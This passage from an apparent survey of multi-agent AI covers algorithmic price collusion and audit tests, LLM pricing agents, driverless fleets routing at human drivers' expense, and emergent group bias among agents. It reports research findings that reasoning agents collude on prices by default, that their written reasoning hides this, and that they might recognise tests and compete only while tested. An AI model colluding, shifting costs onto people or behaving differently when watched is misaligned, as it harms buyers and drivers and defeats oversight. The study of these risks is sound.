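With a learner that meets the calibrated standard, neither seller could gain much in the long run by switching to another algorithm. The learner is already charging its best price, and if the second seller always charged slightly less than the learner, the learner would adapt and the high prices would collapse. The result challenges the common view among economists that high prices come either from threats or from sellers failing to maximise their profits. An examiner would see no punishment after forcing a price cut and would find no threat in the code.

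The regret test would still catch the second seller. The learner charged almost 1, so the second seller could have earned nearly 1 by always charging slightly less, but it earned only 0.37. Hartline and colleagues point this out in their 2025 reply and add that two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while charging supracompetitive prices. An audit of both sellers would therefore catch a problem that an audit of only one could miss.

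Enforcement could still be awkward, because the second seller fails for setting many of its prices too low, given what the learner charges. It could point out that it was the cheaper seller in most rounds. Buyers would benefit only once it raised those prices to just below the learner's and the learner started undercutting in response.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

The regret test uses records from a market in which buyers may already have overpaid. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes testing earlier, before language-model agents that reason in writing are allowed to make market decisions. It argues that these agents tend to collude by default and that a firm's instructions to them may show no sign of it.

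The main evidence comes from a test in which two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.47. When told only to maximise profit, the agents charged an average of 1.67 and had a profit-gain index of 0.44. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion reduced the index to 0.19, but the average price rose to 1.90, so the agents made less profit even though buyers paid more.

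Changing the model's internal activity worked better. The researchers compared the model's activity at the moments in earlier runs that most raised later profits with its activity at those that most lowered them. They then added the difference to the model's activity, at varying strengths, while it was writing. Pushing the model towards competition lowered the price to 1.49 and the index to 0.01, while pushing it the other way raised the index to 0.78. An agent's written reasoning is not sufficient evidence of whether it is colluding. Other models' ratings of that reasoning did not track these changes, and Lee and Park found no reliable link across nine models between how accurately agents described their pricing and how much they colluded.

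Certification would therefore depend on how agents behave in tests. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Each agent would face copies of itself as well as opponents known to collude or compete. To pass, it would have to charge close to the competitive price. Low profits would not be enough, because they can also result from prices that are far too high. The certificate would cover one set of instructions and lapse if the firm changed them or retrained the model.

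Critics could object that simulated markets are too simple. According to the proposal, however, real markets can make coordination easier, since firms meet repeatedly and demand is often predictable. The regret test does not need the demand function, although it needs a great deal of data, so the proposal goes too far in claiming that nobody can measure collusion in real markets because that function is unknown.

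Another objection is that tacit collusion is generally lawful for people, so banning it for machines would be a double standard. According to the proposal, the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it is difficult for people to do and hard for courts to verify. This argument, like Sethi's, supports changing the law but does not show that the agents break existing law.

The evidence is also too narrow to justify presuming that every reasoning agent colludes. Most of it comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, although the researchers report similar behaviour in larger versions. GPT-5.4 responded better to instructions not to collude. Other experiments have found large differences between models, which is a good reason to test each agent rather than assume the result.

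Testing could become a heavy burden. Ten models with five sets of instructions each make 50 agents, which can form 1,275 different two-seller markets. A broader certificate would require less testing but would be less reliable, because small changes in wording can affect prices so much. Agents might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts. Under the proposal, testers could look for signs of this in the model's internal activity. A regulator could also require certified agents to keep the records needed for the regret test, so that their behaviour can be checked after deployment.

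### The tests compared

| Test | Data needed | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly flags | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins against a competitive benchmark | Prices and estimates of costs and demand | Large overcharges, whatever the cause | Wrongly flags sellers after unnoticed cost or demand shocks | Competition authorities, researchers |
| Unusually stable prices | A long series of prices, ideally with costs | High prices that hardly move | Misses price cycles; wrongly flags competitors with steady costs | Competition authorities, researchers, online marketplaces |
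| Forced price cut | Working copies of the agents and a realistic simulated market | High prices that depend on punishment | Misses overcharging by mistake and agents that recognise the test | Software suppliers, or regulators with access to the agents |
| Prohibited properties | Source code, or the program itself | Explicit threats | Misses strategies hidden in learned values; may flag ordinary responses to price cuts | Regulators or courts with technical experts |
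| Regret test | Each seller's prices, probabilities and sales, and a range of plausible costs | Forgone profit, whether from threats or mistakes | Misses collusion if the cost range is too wide or only one seller is audited; wrongly flags poor pricing and sellers with too few records | Regulators, online marketplaces, or sellers checking themselves |
| Certification | The agent, its instructions and a varied set of opponents | Agents that overcharge in the test markets | Misses agents that behave differently in real markets or against new rivals | An independent certifier or regulator, before deployment |

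## Fleets of driverless cars choosing routes

Every car on a busy road delays the others, so drivers can harm each other just by choosing a route. A fleet of driverless cars could learn to shorten its own journeys by shifting delay onto human drivers. It could also learn routes that save everyone time. So far, the evidence for both comes from theory and simulation rather than real fleets.

### A new road that slows everyone down

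The standard model of route choice dates from 1952, when John Wardrop described how traffic settles if every driver takes the fastest route. In equilibrium, no single driver can save time by switching routes, so all the routes in use between two places take the same time, though they may all be slow.

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that building a road can make this equilibrium worse for every driver. Suppose 1,000 people drive from a suburb to the city centre by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 30 minutes, and a narrow bridge, which takes 30 minutes if all 1,000 drivers use it and proportionally less if fewer do. The northern route starts with its bridge, and the southern route ends with its bridge. Drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 15 minutes and the trip takes everyone 45 minutes.

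The city then opens a link between the two bridges, so short that it takes no time to drive. Drivers can now cross both bridges and avoid both wide roads. If a share f of them take this short cut and the rest split evenly, the travel times are

short cut: 30 + 30f minutes

either original route: 45 + 15f minutes.

The first driver to try the short cut arrives in 30 minutes. The short cut stays faster as long as anyone still uses the original routes, so eventually everyone takes it. Each bridge then takes 30 minutes and the whole journey takes 60, which is 15 minutes longer than before the new road opened. Nobody gains by going back, because an original route now also takes 60 minutes.

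The average journey takes 45 + 15f² minutes, which is lowest when nobody uses the short cut. In equilibrium the drivers spend a total of 1,000 hours on the road when they could spend 750, so the price of anarchy, the ratio of these totals, is 4/3. This is the highest possible value when the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) calculates much lower values, between 1.01 and 1.04, for five road networks, including those of Barcelona and part of Berlin.

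### Fleets that gain at human drivers' expense

Central control of a fleet might help. Suppose one company runs 200 of the 1,000 cars and wants to minimise their total travel time. It would take all of them off the short cut. Its cars would then need 57 minutes and the other 800 drivers 54, so everyone would do better than 60 minutes. But each of the company's cars could save 3 minutes by returning to the short cut, so cars that chose their own routes would not keep to this plan.

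In simulations with more realistic drivers, fleets have tended to harm the people who still drive. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers on the road network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each driver made the same trip every day and chose among three routes. After 1,000 simulated days, driverless cars replaced 377 of the drivers, just under a third. Each car learned separately, using a version of Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The remaining drivers kept their habits for 3,000 days and then adapted for 2,000 more.

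The researchers gave the whole fleet one of six objectives in each run and compared final travel times with those before the change.

| Objective | Goal of each car | Fleet's travel time | Human drivers' travel time | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Minimise its own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | Minimise its own time and the fleet's average | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
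| Competitive | Minimise its own time and maximise the human average | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social | Minimise its own time and everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | Minimise everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | Maximise the human average | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four objectives, including the one called social, all benefited the fleet at human drivers' expense, even though total travel time fell and traffic became more efficient overall. The harm was small, since 0.7% of a ten-minute journey is about four seconds. With only three runs per objective, the differences among these four are too small to rank them.

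On the most closely examined trip, self-serving cars crowded onto the fastest routes, and a few more human drivers ended up on the slowest. The malicious fleet used the slowest route more than other fleets did. That route had priority at a junction, so cars on it could hold up traffic on the other two routes.

The altruistic cars did badly even by their own standard, possibly because a single car hardly affects the average and so learns little about which route is better for others. Altruism can also fail for reasons unrelated to learning. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, give conditions under which cars that minimise total cost improve traffic, worsen it or leave it unchanged once self-interested drivers respond.

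The effect on human drivers also depends on the size of the fleet. In *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers choosing between two routes, with the driverless cars under central control. Small selfish fleets benefited while making human drivers worse off. Large fleets could shorten journeys for everyone, and human drivers then gained more than the fleet, although travel times became less equal.

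In this model, people misjudge travel times, which can leave one route faster than the other. A small fleet can send all its cars that way, but a large one would clog the route and has to spread out. The company in the bridge example had no faster route to use, because the human drivers made no mistakes and every route took equally long. Jamróz and colleagues likewise found that drivers who judge routes more accurately may be harder to exploit. In a simulation of Manhattan in *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), the fleet's advantage over human drivers shrank as its share of the cars rose from 12.5% to 20%.

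A company running a fleet might profit from slowing human drivers down. When Jamróz and colleagues let people choose between driving themselves and joining the fleet, strategies that lengthened human drivers' journeys could increase the fleet's market share.

No law appears to forbid most of these outcomes specifically. Traffic rules mainly concern how a car drives, and taking the fastest open route is ordinarily legal no matter how many other cars do the same. A fleet that set out to block other cars might fall under rules against obstruction or abuse of a dominant position. Jamróz and colleagues think that some regulation of fleet strategies may become indispensable.

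### When many cars learn at once

Driverless cars that are still learning to choose routes can slow everyone down, themselves included. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), 22 drivers choose between a short road that has to give way at a junction and a longer one that has priority. In one equilibrium everyone takes the short road and the average journey is 53 seconds, while in the other everyone takes the long road and the average is 66 seconds.

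The researchers started with all the drivers on the short road. When one car became driverless, every algorithm they tried found the best route. When ten cars became driverless, five of the seven algorithms never settled, even after thousands of simulated days of training. The average journey for all 22 drivers rose to between 67 and 72 seconds. Each driverless car was trying to learn about traffic that the other nine kept changing. Some algorithms had trouble with as few as four driverless cars.

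The other two algorithms did settle, after training equivalent to years of commuting. But when human drivers could also change routes, average journey times under these algorithms rose to 70 and 72 seconds.

A company could train its cars in a simulator before putting them on the road. Psarou and colleagues reply that no simulator yet models human route choice well enough, so some learning would have to happen in real traffic. They have a point about the simulators, but their result does not show that fleets will generally fail to learn. In Csömör, 377 cars learning at the same time under the self-serving objectives shortened their journeys.

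### Making each car count the delay it causes

If a car learns little from everyone's average travel time, it may learn more from a measure of its own effect. Economists call the extra cost that one more driver imposes a marginal cost. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), car i tries to maximise

r_i = −e_i − β · m_i,

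where e_i is its own travel time, m_i is the delay it causes to everyone else and β is the weight on that delay. To find m_i, the researchers simulate the day twice, once with the car and once without it, while all other cars keep their routes and departure times. They then add up the differences:

m_i = Σ (e_j with car i − e_j without car i), over all other vehicles j.

In the bridge example, one more car adds 0.03 minutes to a crossing. With all 1,000 drivers on the short cut, each car therefore delays the others by about 30 minutes in total on each bridge. At β = 1, a car adds this whole delay to its own travel time, so the short cut counts as 60 + 60 = 120 minutes and an original route as 60 + 30 = 90. Cars leave the short cut until it is empty, when both options count as 60 minutes and the average journey is back to 45. If β is only 0.1, about 82% of cars stay on the short cut and the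 average falls to 55 minutes. Even a small weight shortens the average journey, at least when every car has the incentive and responds to it perfectly.

An earlier version of the incentive made learning faster. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) returned to the two-road problem with 22 drivers. They calculated that, on one simulated day, a car on the priority road delayed another by 21 seconds. To keep such extreme values from dominating the total, they compressed each delay to a number between −1 and 1 before adding them up.

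With the incentive, some algorithms came close to the best solution in about 100 days. For one type of Q-learning, human drivers' average journey fell from 70 seconds to 52, and the driverless cars' from 64 to 59. No car had to keep taking a slower route for the group's benefit, because the best route for each car was also the best for the group. When Psarou and colleagues used the real road network of Saint-Arnoult, where what is best for each car conflicts with what is best for the group, total travel time for 111 drivers fell by only 5 seconds out of about 27,500, well within the variation between runs.

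The 2026 study is a stronger test. It used the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France, trained the cars for 10,000 simulated days and then measured travel times over another 100. Human drivers' habits stayed fixed during training. The table shows how travel times changed in Ingolstadt when 40% of its 1,035 vehicles became driverless. For the cars that had the incentive, β was 0.1.

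| Driverless cars with the incentive | Human drivers | Fleet | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| The 10% with the most influence on traffic | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% |
| The 40% with the most influence | +1.25% | −3.78% | −0.76% |
| All | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |

The incentive reduced the harm to human drivers by about a third, but they were still worse off than before the fleet arrived. Psarou and colleagues conclude that the fleet gained as well. However, its extra gain was 0.05 percentage points and its results varied by about 0.7 points between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the fleet had no noticeable loss.

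When the weight β rose from 0.1 to 0.2, human drivers gained another 0.1 points but the fleet lost 1.3, and total travel time became slightly worse than with selfish cars. But in the bridge example, traffic kept improving as β rose to 1. Noise may explain the difference. Removing one car from a detailed simulation can shift hundreds of other journeys by small amounts, which may hide the effect of that car's route.

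The method requires more than four million extra simulations for 414 cars over 10,000 days. Limiting the incentive to the most influential 40% of cars reduces this extra work by about 40%, even counting the work of identifying them, but it creates unfairness within the fleet. When only the most influential 10% had the incentive, their journeys became 0.18% longer than before they were driverless. The selfish cars' journeys became 4.21% shorter, which would give passengers good reason to prefer them.

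### Cycles that help drivers and hurt buyers

Drivers can also benefit from coordination that nobody designed. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, put 100 Q-learning programs in a network with the same structure as the bridge example. Each program tried only to shorten its own journey and picked a route at random 1% of the time. Average travel time repeatedly fell sharply towards the best possible level and then crept back up, so the programs did not stay at the equilibrium. The pattern resembles a petrol price cycle, in which prices jump and then fall.

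The cause is out-of-date information. Like the Q-learning sellers, each program updates its estimate only for the option it has just chosen. While the short cut fills up, the estimates for the original routes still reflect lighter traffic. Once the short cut seems slower than those routes, many programs leave it at about the same time, and everyone's journey becomes faster. Programs that occasionally choose the short cut at random then record faster journeys there, and the others drift back. Averaged over the cycle, journeys are shorter than in equilibrium. The best results came with a fast learning rate, which gave the latest journey a weight of around 0.6 to 0.8. With a weight of 0.01, the cycles were long and traffic was often close to the equilibrium.

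Sellers can fall into the same kind of pattern. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, two Q-learners return to high prices because their estimates for those prices are out of date. In both cases the programs do better than they would in equilibrium. The sellers gain because their customers pay more, but on this road every driver is one of the learners, so nobody outside the group is harmed. If half the cars had human drivers, those drivers might be.

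The right policy for driverless cars can therefore be the opposite of the right policy for sellers' pricing programs. Carissimo and colleagues found that when routing programs also learned from travel times on routes they had not taken, they stopped cycling and journeys became longer. Sellers' programs also stop cycling if they update their estimates for every price at the same speed. The same change would help buyers but slow down drivers. A traffic authority might want to delay or withhold information that a competition authority would want sellers' programs to use.

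The useful cycles would be hard to maintain if each car's designer chose its settings. When all the other programs have a learning rate of 0.6, a designer can get shorter journeys by choosing about 0.01, because a slow learner is less easily misled by the fluctuations they cause. Carissimo and colleagues found no single learning rate that everyone would want to keep, and most of the benefit disappeared when designers chose their own. A company or authority that controlled all the cars could impose a good rate on them all.

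They also suggest that cycles with high average prices are evidence that the designers of pricing programs have colluded over their settings. But they did not simulate a market, and sellers could end up with identical settings by using the same software with its defaults. Such cycles could at most serve as a screen for collusion.

### Taking turns on the slow route

Telling cars which route to take is a more direct way to reduce total travel time. But the best plan for the group often gives some people slower journeys than others. Hoffmann and colleagues propose that drivers take turns. In their simplest example, three drivers need 5 minutes each when they choose for themselves. A coordinated plan would take 3, 3 and 6 minutes, which is 12 in total instead of 15, but nobody wants to be the third driver. If a different driver takes the slow route each day, all three average 4 minutes.

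Such a rotation always exists for people making the same trip. With 18 drivers, if everyone moves one place along the list of route assignments each day, then after 18 days each driver will have used every route as often as the others have. Shorter rotations are often possible. Suppose the best plan puts 4 drivers on a 15-minute route, 6 on a 14-minute route and 8 on a 9-minute route, for an average of 12 minutes. Eight people can alternate between the 15-minute and 9-minute routes and each average 12 minutes after two days. The other ten can rotate through the remaining places and reach the same average after five days.

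Some rotations would be too long to be practical in a real city. In Barcelona, the median rotation took 11 days, but 5% took more than 90 and the longest took 777. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also tested a simpler rule, which gives the fastest routes each day to the people who have lost the most time so far. Across the five networks, it removed more than 80% of the initial inequality within five days, although it does not guarantee perfect equality. People also usually lose little time on a bad day. For 80% of trips in Barcelona, the slowest route in the plan took less than a minute longer than the fastest.

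Drivers could still cheat by taking a fast route on their slow day. One remedy is to expel those who do. In the three-driver example, a cheater saves at most 3 minutes once, but if expulsion brought back the old 5-minute journeys, they would lose an average of a minute a day from then on. A similar threat keeps two sellers' prices high, but this one protects an arrangement that saves everyone time.

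Rotation evens out travel times only among people with the same starting point and destination, so it cannot help them if the plan makes their average journey longer. In Barcelona, the plan with the lowest total travel time made the average journey longer on 17.5% of trips. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest a rule that no trip may take longer on average than it would if drivers chose their own routes, but they leave calculating such a plan to future research.

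## Agents that learn to give one group less

A traffic coordinator can share out slow journeys by assigning them in turn. Agents that bargain directly have no coordinator, and whatever division they come to expect can become a convention. If they can see which group a partner belongs to, the convention may give one group less, even though no agent started out preferring one group. Simple models show how this happens, and experiments with AI agents have reproduced parts of the process, but most of these experiments use arbitrary labels instead of legally protected groups.

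### Dividing ten

Two agents have 10 to divide. Each demands 4, 5 or 6 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. The table shows what an agent receives.

| Agent's own demand | Partner demands 4 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

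If each agent sticks to a single demand, there are three equilibria: both demand 5, or either agent demands 6 and the other 4. All three divide the full amount, so the unequal splits are as efficient as the equal one. But neither agent has a better claim, so the unequal splits are unfair by the standard of equal shares.

When all agents look alike, a 6–4 split cannot become the general rule, because nothing indicates which agent should demand 6. The population can settle on everyone demanding 5, or it can get stuck in a mixture in which two thirds demand 4 and one third demand 6. Both demands then earn 4 on average, so no agent gains by switching. But a fifth of the total is wasted on average, because pairs that both demand 6 get nothing and pairs that both demand 4 leave 2 unclaimed.

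Now give each agent a visible marker, green or blue, that has no bearing on what it deserves. Let h be the share of greens who demand 6 from blues, while the other greens demand 5. A blue agent that demands 4 always gets 4, and one that demands 5 gets 5(1 − h) on average. Demanding 4 is better when

4 > 5(1 − h), which gives h > 0.2.

Chance alone can push a small population past this 20% tipping point. Suppose a blue agent judges greens by its last ten meetings with them, and three of those greens happened to demand 6. It expects to earn 4 by demanding 4 but only 3.5 by demanding 5, so it demands 4. Greens who meet such blues learn that blues accept less. Once more than five sixths of blues demand 4 and the rest demand 5, a green earns more by demanding 6 than 5. From then on, each side's expectations are correct. A blue agent that demands 5 gets nothing, so it goes back to 4.

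### Classes built on meaningless markers

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated this process with 50 dark and 50 light agents of identical ability, which could each demand 30, 50 or 70% of the total. Each agent remembered the demands in its last 20 encounters and usually chose the demand that would have earned the most against past partners of the same colour as its current one. It chose at random a fifth of the time.

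Runs that started from different random histories produced different societies. In one, nearly all the agents ended up dividing equally. In another, agents of the same colour shared equally after 225 periods, but when the two colours met, the dark agents took 70 and the light agents 30. In a third, the dark agents ended up dominant, and the light agents could not settle on a division even among themselves.

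Axtell and colleagues show that equal division is the most stable outcome in the very long run. This may be because a larger share of a group must deviate to overturn an equal convention than an unequal one. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, an equal convention breaks down if more than 20% of one group start demanding 6, and an unequal one breaks down if more than 17% of the disadvantaged group demand 5. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, which match those in the simulation, the thresholds are 40% and 29%. But a small inequality is easier to establish than a large one, because the group that gives way loses less.

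Agents may take too long to reach equal division for that outcome to matter. Even without markers, ten agents that each remembered 13 encounters needed more than 100,000 periods on average to move from the wasteful mixture to equal division. With ten agents of each colour, agents escaped a class system so rarely that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long it took.

### Why a small group can lose out

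The philosopher Cailin O'Connor extended this work to gender, race and religion in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) lists three conditions that are together enough for inequality to emerge: individuals recognise social categories, act differently according to category, and learn to do what benefits them. AI agents that learn from experience could meet all three if they can see, for example, which company or country a partner represents.

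*Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) found that a group's size can also put it at a disadvantage. Suppose 20 agents in a population of 100 are blue and 80 are green, and they meet at random. About 81% of a blue agent's meetings are with greens, but only about 20% of a green agent's meetings are with blues. Blues therefore learn how to deal with greens four times as fast as greens learn how to deal with blues.

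Agents first learn to be cautious, because against a partner equally likely to demand 4, 5 or 6, demanding 4 earns an average of 4, demanding 5 about 3.3 and demanding 6 only 2. Blues settle on 4 while most greens are still trying different demands. By the time the greens have had enough meetings to learn from, they face a group that demands 4, so demanding 6 earns them the most. The two groups have the same abilities and the same learning rule, and neither is prejudiced. Theorists call this the cultural Red King effect, after a similar advantage for slowly evolving species in biology.

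Power makes an unequal outcome more likely. Suppose that if bargaining fails, greens still get 3 from another source and blues get nothing. A green agent that demands 5 then earns 5 − 2h on average, where h is now the share of blues demanding 6. It gives way only if more than half of the blues demand 6, whereas a blue agent gives way if more than 20% of greens do. O'Connor reports that a few powerful members can gain an advantage for their whole group, because others apply what they learn from those few to everyone with the same marker.

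An unequal convention is hard to reform one agent at a time. A blue agent persuaded that it deserves 5 still gets nothing when it demands 5 from a green agent. O'Connor therefore expects moral education to achieve little unless many people change their demands together. The convention is weaker when people can change their markers or when the markers are hard to read. A designer of AI agents could withhold the marker, though this fails if the agents can infer it from something else.

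### From a model to real discrimination

In a review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, Watkins and Smead (2020) object that the minority effect is a possible cause of inequality but has not been shown to be a plausible cause of real cases. Small changes to the payoffs can reverse it. Suppose agents can demand only 4 or 6. Against a partner equally likely to make either demand, demanding 4 earns 4 and demanding 6 earns 3 on average, so the minority learns to demand 4. If the only demands are 3 and 7, they earn 3 and 3.5, so the minority learns to demand 7 and the majority learns to demand 3. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2023) likewise finds that majorities gain in high-conflict games and minorities in low-conflict ones.

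Many real cases do not fit the minority effect. Under apartheid, for example, a powerful minority oppressed the majority. Watkins and Smead consider power and historical precedent more plausible causes of most real inequality. They also question why societies would coordinate by gender in particular. In their simulations of agents dividing tasks, 61.1% of populations came to rely on a trait with three values, such as eye colour, and 38.9% on gender. A trait with three values is more useful because randomly paired agents are more likely to differ on it.

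O'Connor answers part of the objection by treating power as a cause in its own right and by finding unequal conventions in many different models, so the general result does not depend on the minority effect. O'Connor also accepts that free bargaining leaves out the coercion in colonial history. There is also some evidence from people. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin had 112 participants play a bargaining game repeatedly in 14 trials, and members of minority groups ended up with fewer resources.

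The experiment makes the minority effect more credible, but it cannot show what caused any particular inequality outside the laboratory. The models support a more limited conclusion, that unequal treatment can arise or persist without prejudice and so is not proof of it. Causes are easier to identify in AI agents, because a researcher can inspect their payoffs, swap the group markers and run the population again.

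### Biases that appear only in a group

In the bargaining model, chance determines which group gets less, so separate populations may favour different groups. Copies of one language model could instead favour the same group in every population. When Ashery and colleagues had language models settle on a shared letter, some letters won far more often than others, even where the models' first choices showed no significant preference.

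In the test with only the letters Q and M, the bias came from how agents reacted to their histories. After one success, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after one failure it almost always switched, whether the letter was Q or M. Agents began to favour M only when they had two results to consider, and they chose it 56.3% of the time in the third interaction.

The individual models were not strictly unbiased, and some also preferred certain letters from the start. With ten letters to choose from, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 showed significant individual bias, but Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

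The bias also affected how easily a few dissenters could overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues let a population agree on one letter and then added agents that always used the other. The share of dissenters needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any dissenters. In the bargaining game, the tipping point depends only on payoffs, but here it depended on the letter. If language models had a similar bias about which group should give way, the disadvantaged group might need far more dissenters to change the convention.

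Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models could have been repeating what their training data contained about coordination games. When the two researchers described the game to a model, it recognised the type and knew that repeating a successful choice was a good strategy. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original team points out that this strategy would not produce agreement across a population, because different pairs would succeed with different letters and then stick to them. Every model they questioned also assumed that it had a single partner. An agent that knows the game still does not know which letter should win. The models' uneven reactions must still come from their training in some way, but the reply gives good reason to doubt that they were repeating a memorised strategy.

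No agent in these populations lost out because of the chosen letter, since both agents in a successful pair earned the same. The study therefore shows a hidden group-level bias in the choice of arbitrary labels, not unfair treatment. Ashery and colleagues leave conventions about gender and race to future work.

### Teams that share a reward

Agents can treat one another unequally even when they have the same goal. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three simulated pursuers to catch a target. The target moved at speed 1, while the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 during training, so they increasingly had to work together. Teams in which any catch rewarded all three pursuers maintained their performance even at half the target's speed. Pursuers rewarded only for their own catches did much worse once they could no longer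 outrun the target.

In the successful teams, two pursuers herded the target towards the third, which made most of the catches. The third pursuer was no better suited to this role than the others, and training alone determined which pursuer took it.

Grupen and colleagues measured unfairness as the mutual information I(R; Z) between R, the distribution of rewards across the team, and Z, each agent's identity. This is how much knowing an agent's identity tells you about its reward. In a simplified version, one of the three pursuers is picked at random, and the measure is how much its identity tells you about whether it made the catch. If one pursuer makes every catch, knowing which one was picked is enough to tell, and the measure is 0.92 bits. It falls to 0.36 bits if the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, and to zero if they are equal.

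A team that never catches anything also scores zero, so a low score is not always a good result. The measure also credits each catch to the pursuer that made it, although all three received the same reward in training. The inequality would matter to the agents' owners only if payment or credit depended on which agent made the catch.

As a remedy, Grupen and colleagues make all pursuers use the same policy, or rule for turning a situation into an action. If two pursuers swap places, they also swap actions. They prove that I(R; Z) is zero if the pursuers have equal abilities and are equally likely to start in each position. But a shared policy rules out permanent roles, and the team's success rate fell steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9.

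A softer version lets the policies differ but adds a penalty to the training objective:

λ · average of [1 − cos(a_i − a_j)],

where a_i and a_j are the directions that two pursuers would choose in the same situation and λ is the weight on fairness. The penalty is zero if they choose the same direction and largest if they choose opposite ones. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, teams maintained their performance down to a speed of about 0.7 by giving up a little fairness. With λ at 1, they could do worse than under the strict rule. Overall, fairness cost little or nothing down to a speed of 0.8, and then increasingly more as the task became harder.

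Some of that loss comes from the type of constraint. Because the pursuers have equal abilities, a lottery before each chase could decide which one follows the catcher's policy. The team would keep its specialised roles, and each pursuer would make a third of the catches in the long run.

### When several agents share a bias

The colours, letters and pursuer identities in these experiments are all arbitrary labels. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, reserve the term "protected attribute" for a characteristic that should not reduce an agent's expected reward. They give the example of human-driven cars sharing roads with driverless ones. Discrimination law uses a narrower list that includes sex and race. Two studies from 2026 examine characteristics of this kind, but in both the researchers told some agents to be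 biased, so the results show how a bias spreads or shrinks but not how it begins.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had language models predict which students would pass or fail. One agent summarised patterns in the data and another made a prediction. A conventional statistical model also made a prediction, and if the two disagreed, a third agent judged between them. The researchers secretly told some agents to favour women in borderline cases, and in other runs to favour men.

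They measured the effect as

(b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o),

where b is the predicted failure rate without the biased instruction, r is the rate with it, f is the favoured group and o is the other group. If predicted failures fall from 30% to 20% among women and rise from 30% to 35% among men, the score is 0.15. Subtracting the original rates keeps differences that were already in the predictions from counting as an effect of the instruction.

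The table compares the sum of the effects of biasing each of the three agents separately with the effect of biasing all three at once. The instruction was to favour women, and the data covered 395 maths students.

| Model | Separate effects added together | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
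| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of the agents' separate effects, but this was true of only two of the five models, and only Gemini's excess was large compared with the reported uncertainty. In a simpler system without the statistical model and the judge, even Gemini's joint effect (0.497) was smaller than the sum of its separate effects (0.704). The more reliable finding is that, in the system with a judge, telling all three agents to favour women had more effect than telling any one of them, whichever model they used. This did not hold for every model when they were told to favour men.

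The system used the statistical model's prediction when it agreed with the predicting agent's, and sent disagreements to a judge. When only the predicting agent was biased, this reduced the average effect of the bias by 74% compared with the simpler system. The reduction was smaller when the judge had the same bias. With every language-model agent biased in favour of women, Gemini's score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.497 to 0.366.

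### Negotiating over hospital beds

A biased agent may behave differently when its partner argues back. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports on 600 three-round debates between two language-model agents over how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines and nursing time among eight simulated patients. One agent consulted documents on an ethical theory. The other was either neutral or instructed to rank patients by characteristics such as age, gender and race instead of medical need.

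One measure is the share of medical needs met for the worst-off patient. An agent following the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off, scored 0.668 with a neutral partner and 0.593 with a biased one. The biased partner's final proposal scored only 0.061, so debate fell far short of correcting the bias. But when the first agent followed a theory that gives extra weight to disadvantaged people, the biased partner's proposal scored 0.503. The partner's instructions had not changed, which suggests that the other agent's arguments influenced it.

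The biased partners also influenced the ethical agent. Under every theory for which the study reports results, the ethical agent did less for the worst-off patient with a biased partner than with a neutral one. The results also depend on the measure. The biased partner that scored 0.503 had the lowest score of all, 0.167, on a measure that gives more weight to meeting the needs of patients vulnerable because of characteristics such as age and gender.

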